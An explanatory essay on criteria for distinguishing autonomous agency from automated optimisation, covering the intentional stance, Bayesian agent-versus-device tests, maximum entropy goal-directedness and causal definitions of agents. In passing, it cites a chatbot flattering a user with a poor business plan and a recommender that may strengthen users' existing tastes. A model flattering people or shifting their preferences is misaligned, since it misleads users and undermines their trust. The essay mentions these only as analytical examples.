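# Criteria distinguishing autonomous agency from automated optimisation in AI systems

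## The question and the terms it needs

In automated optimisation, a machine selects options by how well they score on a measure that somebody supplied. Autonomous agency is harder to define. Roughly, a system has it if it acts on its own account, and stronger definitions also require that it decide for itself what goals to pursue. Computer scientists, philosophers and biologists have proposed several criteria for distinguishing the two, but they disagree about which criteria matter and whether the distinction is sharp.

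A film recommender uses a viewer's ratings of several hundred films to predict how they would rate one they haven't seen. If the viewer has liked thrillers for ten years, it will recommend more thrillers and will mostly be right. Then one winter the viewer takes up Japanese silent films, after a conversation with a neighbour or for no reason they could name. Nothing in the earlier ratings pointed to this change. The predictions may be good again after a month of new ratings, but the recommender will have adjusted to a change that the viewer initiated.

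Surprise alone doesn't explain why the viewer seems to be an agent and the recommender a mere optimiser. The viewer's turn had causes too, and a system with access to the neighbour's messages might have predicted it. A programmer could also make the recommender suggest random films from outside a viewer's record, which would make it more surprising without making it any more of an agent.

### Optimisation, objectives and policies

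A satnav that compares three routes and picks the quickest is optimising, which means it selects among options by their score on a measure. The measure, here minutes of driving, is its objective. If the driver asks for the shortest route instead, the satnav has a different objective and may pick a different route from the same map. When engineers write an objective as numbers, they call it a reward or utility function.

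A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. "Brake if the light is red" is a one-line policy. A neural network that turns a camera image into a steering angle is also a policy, defined by millions of adjustable numbers. People can write a policy by hand or produce one by training a system.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to train a policy. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more. A program learning a video game, with the score as its reward, starts by pressing buttons more or less at random, and the presses that tend to lead to points become more frequent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the usual objective as the reward added up over time, so a move that earns nothing now can be the better one if it leads to more reward later. The programmer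 chooses the reward but may still be surprised by the resulting policy.

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory, so that it takes actions and receives their results. If asked to find a restaurant for six people, it can search the web, read the results, and search again if every restaurant is full.

### Four test cases

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and compares it with a setpoint chosen by the householder, say 20 degrees. It switches the heating on below 19.5 and off above 20.5. This rule is its whole policy and never changes, and the device keeps no record of what followed earlier switchings. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold. Strictly speaking, the thermostat doesn't even optimise, since it never scores one option against another. The designer compared the options, and the device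 applies the resulting rule.

The film recommender learns in training by predicting ratings that viewers have already given. An algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. For example, a prediction of 4.2 for a film the viewer gave a 3 is off by 1.2. In use, the recommender scores the films in the catalogue for a given viewer and shows the highest-scoring ones. Commercial systems have moved beyond star ratings. AI Engineer's (2025) write-up of a Netflix talk describes a model that turns a member's history into a representation of that member and uses it to predict future events, including the next title. What a recommender shows also affects what people watch, and therefore its later training data, but the basic film recommender does not account for this.

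A chess engine has the rules of chess built in, so it can compute the exact position that any move leads to. The textbook version looks ahead through moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move whose worst outcome is best. Suppose one move wins a rook if the opponent blunders (+5) but loses a pawn against the best reply (−1), while another gives +0.3 whatever the opponent does. The engine plays the second. Programmers used to write the scoring by hand, but some newer engines learn it through reinforcement learning, by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves. These engines find moves that no human taught them, but their objective stays fixed, even when they are losing.

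A language model by itself takes in text, returns text and stops. A language-model agent keeps going because it has a harness, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the software that provides the control loop and runs the tools. In each pass through the loop, the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. For example, an agent given a program that fails one of its tests works without a prewritten sequence of steps. It opens some files, edits a line, runs the tests, gets a different error message and edits again, until the tests pass or its budget runs out. Notes it saves along the way carry over to later steps.

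The agent's training usually has several stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across vast amounts of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers, and RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. So a model that predicts preferences, as the film recommender does, helps shape the agent's behaviour.

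Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes such agents from ordinary software by saying that a process executes a program while an agent pursues a goal. This distinction rests on a scale that runs from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable parameters and then planners, to systems that work out a course of action only once they are given a goal. The four cases fall along this scale roughly in order.

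Foster considers two obvious objections. The first is that a trained model is a fixed function while it runs, so in one sense its policy exists in advance, just as the thermostat's does. The second is that planning on demand is old, since the Remote Agent software did it aboard a spacecraft a quarter of a century ago. Foster answers that engineers gave the older planners an explicit model of what each action does, whereas a language-model agent has to work out as it goes what a tool will do and whether it can reverse a step. That seems right as engineering, but it leaves open whether the difference marks the beginning of agency or just a harder kind of search.

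### Three things called autonomy

Engineers mostly use "autonomy" to mean working unattended. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses it for the degree to which an agent acts without human intervention, so an agent that keeps pausing for approval has little of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide autonomy into levels. At A.0 a system can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates; at A.3 it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions; at A.5 it does everything without oversight or control. This ability to carry out tasks for long stretches without human intervention can be called "operational autonomy", and it doesn't require a system to have any purposes of its own. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, counts an agent as autonomous when it plans and acts without approval at each step, and the goals it plans for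 are the user's.

The A.5 level also includes a condition separate from needing no help, which is that nobody may overrule the system. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, reserves "autonomous" for systems that meet this second condition. The test is whether anyone holds a mandate over the agent, meaning a revocable record of what it may do on that person's behalf. If someone does, the agent is "delegated". A self-driving car therefore counts as delegated when its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even if it drives all day without a hand on the wheel. In Ferreira's scheme, owning a machine or being able to switch it off doesn't amount to a mandate. An agent can also be autonomous when its builder gave it its goals, as long as the builder keeps no authority over how it pursues them.

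Many readers will find that last point odd, because a third understanding of autonomy depends entirely on where the goals come from. This is autonomy of goals, the ability to form, assess and change one's own goals, not just to choose means to given ones. The physicist David Deutsch has this in mind when he holds that real thinkers choose their goals. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) comes close to this with "self-directedness", which it lists separately from self-sufficiency. But it uses the term for both freedom from outside control and self-generated goals, which Ferreira separates.

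A system can have one of these kinds of autonomy without the others. The self-driving car works unattended, but it answers to its owner and didn't choose where to go. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing itself, since it works alone and answers to no principal. Ferreira also describes its goals as its own. That is true in the sense that nobody else now has authority over them, but whoever wrote the reward decided that the program should try to win. People can have goals of their own while lacking the other kinds of autonomy. A patient recovering from a stroke may need help with every movement and still decide what to do that day. A fifteen-year-old can develop a passion for the drums while still being under their parents' authority.

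### What philosophers mean by an action

This still leaves the question of how acting differs from moving or giving an output. The standard theory in philosophy, much disputed but still the usual starting point, is that an action is behaviour explained by the agent's beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson's 1963 version shaped the later debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates it with Larry, who wants a haircut and goes to Gus the barber, believing he can get one there. Larry's desire and belief together form his "primary reason" for going. They explain why going seemed worthwhile to him, and they also caused him to go.

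On Davidson's account, a belief and a desire explain an action only if they cause it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus for a haircut, but also likes cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either belief-desire pair would make sense of the trip, but only the one about the haircut explains it, because only that one caused him to go. Many later philosophers put an intention between the reason and the movement, since people want many things they never try to get.

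Davidson himself raised the best-known difficulty for his theory. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but it wasn't an action. One repair is to require that the behaviour stay sensitive to circumstances throughout. A climber who was letting go intentionally would do it differently if the rope were sticky. This repair may be more useful for machines than the original theory, since an experimenter can change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adjusts.

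The theory may apply to machines, since it doesn't mention a biological body. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents it, a being can act intentionally if it has the right functional organisation, in which states such as beliefs and desires cause the right movements in the right way. Most defenders require real internal states that represent the world, while Daniel Dennett's intentional stance requires only that treating a system as having beliefs and desires predicts what it does. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that attributing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively. McCarthy's favourite example was a thermostat with three possible beliefs: too cold, too hot and fine. Davidson, by contrast, held that only creatures with language have such attitudes, a condition that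 clearly excluded machines in 1982 but does so less clearly now.

Other philosophers find the theory too demanding, because simple organisms seem to act without representing anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also don't require humanlike mental states, and they point out that a robot can navigate a room without humanlike beliefs about it.

### The quarrel over the word "agent"

The word "agent" has long been used loosely in AI. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces it to a 1973 paper on computing and cites a 1995 warning that it might become a "noise term". Bent thinks the warning came true. At one recent conference, a paper used "agents" for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and another used it for players trained by reinforcement learning in games such as hide and seek. Lassiter and Bent (2026),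 in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no standard definition. They compare OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which describes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools.

Whether the test cases count as agents depends on the definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes the thermostat. A 2023 definition rules the thermostat out because it excludes behaviour specified in advance. *ASTELD* requires a large language model as the controller, which excludes the chess engine however well it plays.

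As a remedy, Bent proposes three minimum conditions for agency. The system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through multi-step planning and "not just optimization", and adapt those goals to circumstances. It must also keep an up-to-date representation of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. A robot vacuum cleaner meets all three conditions, but a basic chatbot doesn't. Recommenders and language models with tools are borderline, depending on their design.

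The first and third conditions are fairly easy to check, but the second is harder. A chess engine plans many moves ahead by optimising, so the phrase "not just optimization" relies on the distinction the conditions are meant to draw. Ferreira's minimum requirement is higher, and includes some graded weighing of how much a situation matters given what the system already holds. The thermostat fails this requirement because it only compares two numbers, while a coding agent that weighs the risk of a command before running it passes. But weighing is also a matter of degree, and Ferreira allows that a borderline score on one element can decide a system's classification.

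A single definition of agency is probably not enough, because people who ask whether a machine is an agent are asking several questions. Does a thermostat act, or does it only react? When a chess engine gives up its queen, does it have a reason? When a language-model agent repairs a program, is it pursuing the user's goals, the developer's or its own? If it writes something nobody has written before, is that new in any sense that matters? And can anyone who knows the answers to these questions predict what it will do next?

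## Agency as the description that predicts behaviour best

On Dennett's view, a machine has goals to the extent that attributing them to it predicts what it does, so nobody has to look inside it to find out whether it has them. Dennett (1971) developed the idea in *Intentional Systems* using the example of a chess-playing computer and an opponent who wants to know its next move.

The opponent could take the physical stance and predict the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle this could be done by following the electricity through the circuits, but it would take far too long to be useful. With a copy of the program, the opponent could instead take the design stance, assuming that the machine works as designed and carrying out its instructions by hand. People take the design stance towards an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at seven without knowing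 whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They need physics only when the clock no longer works as designed, for instance if someone pumps it full of liquid helium, an example from *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981).

By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so an opponent had to rely on the intentional stance. This means treating the machine as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, working out the best move, and expecting the machine to play it. The same method works on a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. An observer attributes to the mouse the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can see, and the desires it ought to have, given what it needs, and correctly expects it to go for the cheese.

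In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. Unlike Davidson, he doesn't ask whether the belief and desire caused the behaviour. He points out that someone who dislikes the word "belief" can call a machine's states belief-analogues without changing the predictions.

In a passage quoted by Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett argues that a being who could calculate the path of every particle would still miss something if it knew only physics. It couldn't explain why people's plans tend to succeed despite all sorts of physical disturbance. That is a good reason to think the intentional stance picks out real patterns and isn't just a convenience for observers who can't do the physics, but it doesn't settle how well the stance must predict a system's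 behaviour before the system has goals. Dennett also applies the stance to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once described to him as always wanting to find the best way to ground. If predictive success alone would count lightning as having goals, the test also needs to consider how well a plainer description would have predicted the same behaviour.

### Devices against agents

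Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. Their test system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An observer sees its path and has to decide whether the triangle is a "device", which reacts to its input according to some rule, or an "agent", which chooses the moves that best serve a goal, with occasional errors.

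A device in this grid responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. There are six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations. A rule assigns one of four moves to each situation, so there are 4^24 rules, or about 280 trillion. The device hypothesis takes a weighted average over all the rules, allowing for random slips, so the observer doesn't have to guess which rule is in force. Its predictions adjust to the triangle's past moves. The first time the triangle meets a situation, each move has a probability of 1/4. If it keeps turning left in that situation, the probability of left rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

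The agent hypothesis is also a mixture, but over goals, one for each of the four balloons. For each goal, a program works out the best moves from every cell. The agent makes one of these moves except when it errs. The mixture averages over all possible error rates and over the four goals, with equal weight on each.

Each mixture assigns a probability to the path that the triangle actually took. Call these D for devices and A for agents. The observer starts with equal priors, meaning a probability of one half for each hypothesis. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves:

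P(agent, given the path) = A / (A + D)

The probability of any particular path is tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report its negative natural logarithm. A lower figure means a better prediction. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the figures are 18.16 for devices and 11.31 for agents. The device mixture therefore gave this path a probability of about 1 in 77 million, and the agent mixture about 1 in 82,000. The second probability is about 940 times the first, so the odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent, a probability of 99.9 per cent.

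| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Changes goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
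| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

A system can be an agent even if it pursues its goal inefficiently. The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It is still strong evidence of an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions would be unlikely to lead there.

The calculation gives the random walk a 0.92 probability of being a device, but neither hypothesis predicts the walk well. An observer who gave every move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6 over a hundred steps, better than both mixtures. The device hypothesis gets a high probability because the calculation divides all the probability between devices and agents, and the device mixture happened to predict slightly less badly.

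For the path with a change of goal, Orseau and colleagues had to extend the agent mixture so that at step t the agent switches to another goal with probability 1/(t+1). Without this extension, the agent figure is 92.14, and the triangle would count as a device. The viewer who took up Japanese silent films poses the same problem, because someone who assumes that people never change their minds will see the change as a malfunction.

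### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The posterior gives the probability that a system is an agent, but it does not measure how strongly the system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of that strength, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under MEG, a system is goal-directed towards an objective to the extent that assuming it is optimising that objective predicts its decisions better than random guessing would.

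To calculate MEG, the observer starts with a candidate objective and considers every average level of success a system could achieve at it, from the worst possible to the best. For each level, the observer finds the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Using these "maximum entropy" policies avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its objective and competence. The observer then picks the one that best predicts the system's actual decisions. The score is the average log-probability that policy gives those decisions, minus the average for random guessing.

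Suppose a mouse can see which of two places, left or right, has cheese, and goes to one of them. The objective gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, so does the best-fitting policy, whose average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, so its log-probability is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, because the best prediction is certain and has a log-probability of 0. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

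A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the range of policies includes the one with the worst possible result, which predicts its behaviour perfectly. Always missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always getting it, so a high score is reasonable even for a measure of how strongly the mouse pursues cheese. Such a mouse is easy to describe as wanting to avoid cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative sign to policies that do worse than random, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

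"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in a four-by-ten grid where a system must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, and wind sometimes blows it one square towards the edge. The score fell towards zero as the policy became more random. It also fell when the policy remained optimal but the goal grew from one square to as many as four, because more policies would have reached the larger goal anyway. MEG therefore measures evidence of optimisation, and an easy goal provides little evidence even when a system pursues it flawlessly.

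If the observer doesn't know the objective, an algorithm can search a class of objectives for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of trying to influence its users' preferences in an unknown direction. The observer would pick users' later preferences as the variable to examine and let the algorithm look for an objective. A film recommender that had no effect on those preferences would score zero, because a system can't be goal-directed towards something it doesn't influence. But if showing thrillers to thriller fans makes them keener on thrillers, the recommender could score well for "strengthen existing tastes" even though its training only rewarded accurate predictions. This is one form of the objection that accidental optima count as agents.

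These calculations are practical in small grids but much harder for large models. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried a method that needs less computation. They generate some policies at random and others by inventing a reward and solving for a near-optimal policy. They measure a policy's goal-directedness by how much likelier the second process is to produce it than the first, and train a classifier to estimate that ratio. In small artificial environments, the most informative feature was whether a policy stayed put. Goal-directed policies did so less often and moved to states with more options.

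Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, some with a training signal on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others with a signal on just one random token in each sequence. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could distinguish the two groups, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This is weaker evidence than the grid results because it shows that the type of training leaves a detectable trace, but a model trained with the one-token signal isn't obviously pursuing a goal more than one trained with the every-token signal.

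### Stones, thermostats and reactive players

Orseau and colleagues point out that a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, since many other paths also end on the ground. Newton's laws predict the exact path with less effort, so the stone doesn't count as an agent by this criterion.

A thermostat can be described by a rule, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", or by a goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". The two descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same switching. Orseau and colleagues take this to be why Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests that we should attribute a goal only if it also unifies behaviour that otherwise looks unrelated. An animal may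 dig, stalk, climb and follow a smell, each in response to a different stimulus, and only the description "looking for food" brings these together. A thermostat has one input and one kind of response, so it has no varied behaviour for a goal to unify.

MEG gives a different result for both because it compares a goal with random guessing rather than with a mechanical rule. A thermostat that always turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a hot one has the same structure as the mouse that always finds the cheese, so it also scores 0.69. Even the stone can score 0.69 if the observer treats "up or down" as its decision and "on the ground" as its target. MEG relies on the observer to pick out something that could sensibly count as a decision, and it can't check that choice. The comparison in *Agents and Devices* is the better test for telling agents from mere mechanisms.

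AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a harder case. It contained a neural network that could play at a high level without searching ahead, simply by reacting to the position on the board. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. Orseau and colleagues conclude that a system can strongly invite the intentional stance even when it is entirely reactive. This conclusion follows directly from making prediction the test, though anyone who thinks agency requires planning will reject it.

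The same reasoning makes a chess engine an agent. However, Dennett admits that his method fails if the observer is worse than the machine at finding the best move, as every human is against a modern engine. Someone who attributes a desire to win to the engine can predict the result with near certainty and still be wrong about most of the difficult moves. Whether this counts as predicting the engine well depends on whether the observer wanted to predict the result or the moves.

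### What a chatbot wants

The intentional stance is easy to take towards a chatbot. If a user asks how to poach an egg, assuming that the chatbot wants to help predicts that it will give instructions, while assuming that it wants to win arguments predicts very little. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* contends that the physical and design stances are not enough for language models, because knowing about graphics cards and neural network layers hardly helps someone write a prompt, and because the models' output is in practice indistinguishable from a person's.

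This conclusion seems premature, because a rough design description, such as "developers trained it to produce answers that people rate highly", also predicts the instructions for the egg. That description may predict better than "wants to help" when the chatbot flatters a user whose business plan is poor. The prediction criterion favours whichever description predicts better across many conversations, so a few agreeable exchanges aren't enough to choose between them.

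Under MEG, any system that always gives the same output for the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, because some objective will reward exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. The observer has to look at something the text affects, such as whether the user's program passes its tests. The description must also include the user's instruction. Otherwise, a language-model agent that repairs a program for one person and books a restaurant for another seems to have no steady aim.

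Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot that passed this test would have real desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that language models are cultural technologies like photocopiers, which pass on information but can't create new content. They argue that this view can accommodate new sentences, whose meaning may derive from human text, but has more trouble when a model makes up a name for something new and seems to refer to it. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these explain its behaviour well, can solve this problem by allowing that the model has beliefs and desires.

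In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) require more than predictive success. They look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and they argue that language models meet important conditions from several theories of representation. A person could accept every prediction the intentional stance yields about a chatbot and still think it matters whether the chatbot has internal representations. One compromise is to speak of quasi-desires, states that satisfy the interpretationist's definition of desire and may or may not be real desires.

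### Whether everything is an agent for some goal

The research programme on "as-if agency" studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, without asking whether it is one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) suppose that an observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer then looks for combinations of beliefs and a goal that would make this behaviour the best possible. The beliefs may be false, so the system could be acting sensibly in an imaginary world.

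With this much freedom, the observer can describe any deterministic system (one whose inputs fix its outputs) as an agent, because some combination of beliefs and a goal makes its behaviour uniquely optimal. The proof uses a world in which the system must do exactly what it does at every step or permanently lose any chance of success. In that world, the triangle running in circles behaves optimally. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo say that their work "calls into question" whether anyone can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents in the way that *Agents and Devices* does.

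In the grid, Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only four goals, and running in circles serves none of them. Their general version allows every computable goal but gives less weight to those with longer descriptions, so a goal that takes n bits to describe has a weight of 2^−n. The goal "make exactly these moves" takes about as long to state as the moves themselves, so attributing it gains nothing over a mechanical description. This is a reasonable reply, and it explains why nobody would attribute that goal to the circling triangle.

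But it makes the verdict depend on how the observer scores descriptions. If only length counts, any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a program that works out what the agent would do. This program has a fixed length, so the device hypothesis can never score worse than the agent hypothesis by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time as well, but then everything may start to look like an agent, because agents' calculations are not penalised. To compensate, they suggest a harsher penalty on goals, such as 2^−2n, but the system's behaviour does not determine that figure.

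McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework lacks an essential part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They can list the goals and beliefs that fit a system but can't yet say which are better, and they suspect that the answer depends on limits on memory and computation. Their position is therefore closer to that of Orseau and colleagues than it first appears. Both allow that any behaviour can be given a goal if the goal is allowed to be complicated enough, and they disagree about whether there is a correct penalty for that complexity. Orseau and colleagues call the probability that a system is an agent subjective and let it vary with what the observer already knows, so they don't claim that all observers would agree on which systems are agents.

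### Goals from somebody else's list

In all of these methods, the observer supplies the candidate goals. The triangle's possible goals are the red, green, blue and magenta balloons. If it instead preferred an empty corner and went there whenever it could, it would be classified as a device or a clumsy seeker of balloons. The switching model allows the triangle's goal to change, but only from one balloon to another. MEG searches a broader range of objectives, but the observer still decides which variables they can involve, and a system whose goal depends on something unmeasured will get a misleadingly low score.

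The methods also don't reliably distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a final outcome only through an intermediate one, it will score at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. If a shopkeeper's actions today affect next week's takings only through tomorrow's stock, the shopkeeper will look at least as devoted to the stock as to the takings. This helps an observer who can't wait a week for evidence, but not one who wants to know what the shopkeeper ultimately cares about.

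A good prediction also doesn't show where a goal came from. Assuming that a chess engine wants to win predicts its play equally well whether a programmer wrote the objective or the engine arrived at it alone. The grid experiments show this more plainly because the experimenter can dictate the triangle's moves. If a person steers the triangle straight to the magenta balloon, the odds are still 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent, even though the goal was only the person's.

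## Agency as adapting when actions have different effects

The triangle's path through the grid shows what it did, but not what it would have done if somebody had moved the balloon halfway through. One way to find out is to move the balloon during a run. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

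Suppose a team of builders is sealed in a large chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day and still finish the house in the blueprint. Billiard balls don't recover like this. If someone nudges one while the balls are moving, they all come to rest in different places than they would have otherwise.

Flint's definition of an optimising system deliberately covers more than agents. A tree qualifies because it grows back even after someone cuts it down at the base, although no one part of it does the optimising. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, but only weakly, since a barrier would stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers lets the system withstand many more disturbances. It also makes the system retargetable, because a small change to the robot's memory would make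 it push the ball uphill instead. *Defining optimization* lists simple cases like the ball as a difficulty for such definitions, because people are usually interested in optimisation that is surprising or impressive.

### Bottle caps, livers and rocks

A simpler definition is that a system optimises something if there is much more of it than there would be without the system. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* gives two counterexamples. Water is far more likely to stay in a bottle with a cap on, but the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose. Filan's liver keeps Filan alive and able to earn money, but it isn't optimising Filan's bank balance.

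The simple definition also excludes some real optimisers, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. For example, a gardener might weed a flower bed that a neighbour would otherwise have weeded. The bed would have been just as tidy without the gardener, but the gardener was still working towards a tidy bed.

Flint's definition is better at excluding the bottle cap, because water that starts inside the bottle merely stays there, and a drop that somebody takes out doesn't go back in. Filan wants a definition that also refers to a system's internal workings, so that people could recognise an optimiser before running it.

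Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, describe a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. They argue that a test based only on actual behaviour, such as the one in *Agents and Devices*, may mistake the rock for an agent. But if the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and the water would have flowed past. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

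Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This is similar to the repair for Davidson's climber example, which required an action to stay sensitive to circumstances, except that here the circumstances are specifically the consequences of acting.

### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse can't see the cheese before it chooses, but it can learn the odds from repeated trials.

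If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese by landing on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead:

P(cheese, going right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese, going left) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

An ordinary causal diagram of this situation has three variables: the mouse's choice, its new position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a "mechanism variable", which specifies how that variable depends on the ones that affect it. The mechanism for the new position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. Picking the mouse up once and putting it on the left changes its position but no mechanism. Making the ice more slippery in every trial changes a mechanism, and gives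 the mouse a chance to learn about the change.

To test for agency, an experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the policy changes too.

| Chance of slipping | Chance cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

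An agent reverses its choice when the cheese moves mostly to the left, or when the ice becomes so slippery that setting off to the left is the best way to reach the right-hand square. A mouse that goes right out of habit does as well as the agent in the first row and fails in the next two. In the last row, going right is still the better choice, so a mouse that keeps going right hasn't failed the test. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to make a change large enough to alter the best choice.

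The method can also separate ends from means, which the prediction-based measures could not do reliably. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. As a further check, the experimenter can cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position. An agent should then stop adapting, because its choice no longer affects anything it wants.

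### Whether the maker or the product is optimising

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooling unit but leaves the thermostat unchanged. In a cold room the thermostat switches the unit on, which makes the room colder, so the unit stays on. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent under this definition. But if its designers had known about the cooling unit, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

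They reach the same verdict about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. A frozen policy won't change when its actions start to have different effects, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. The AlphaGo network that plays without searching ahead is an agent by the prediction test but not by this one. If capturing stones began to lose the game, the network would keep capturing them until somebody retrained it. A chess engine that searches ahead can pass if someone can give it new rules. If the new rules change how knights move, it will calculate different moves.

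Including the creation process awkwardly readmits the bottle cap. If bottles had wider necks, manufacturers would make wider caps, so a cap together with its manufacturer passes the test. A rock together with the plumber who chose it for its size would also pass, while an identical rock that washed into the pipe would not. The two rocks behave identically, so any agency in the first case belongs to the plumber.

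In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and that a system combined with its creation process is a strange object. Asked separately about spinal reflexes, one of the paper's authors replies that a reflex reflects an agentic decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. This author is interested in "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or reshaped by evolution.

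That distinction seems more useful than the idea of inherited agency. It is simpler to say that the designers optimised and the thermostat carries out the result. Flint would resist separating the two, and compares asking which part of a system is the optimiser to asking whether a planet or its star is orbiting. But a thermostat can outlast the company that made it, and once nobody is left to redesign it, its fixed rule alone determines how it responds to a new heater.

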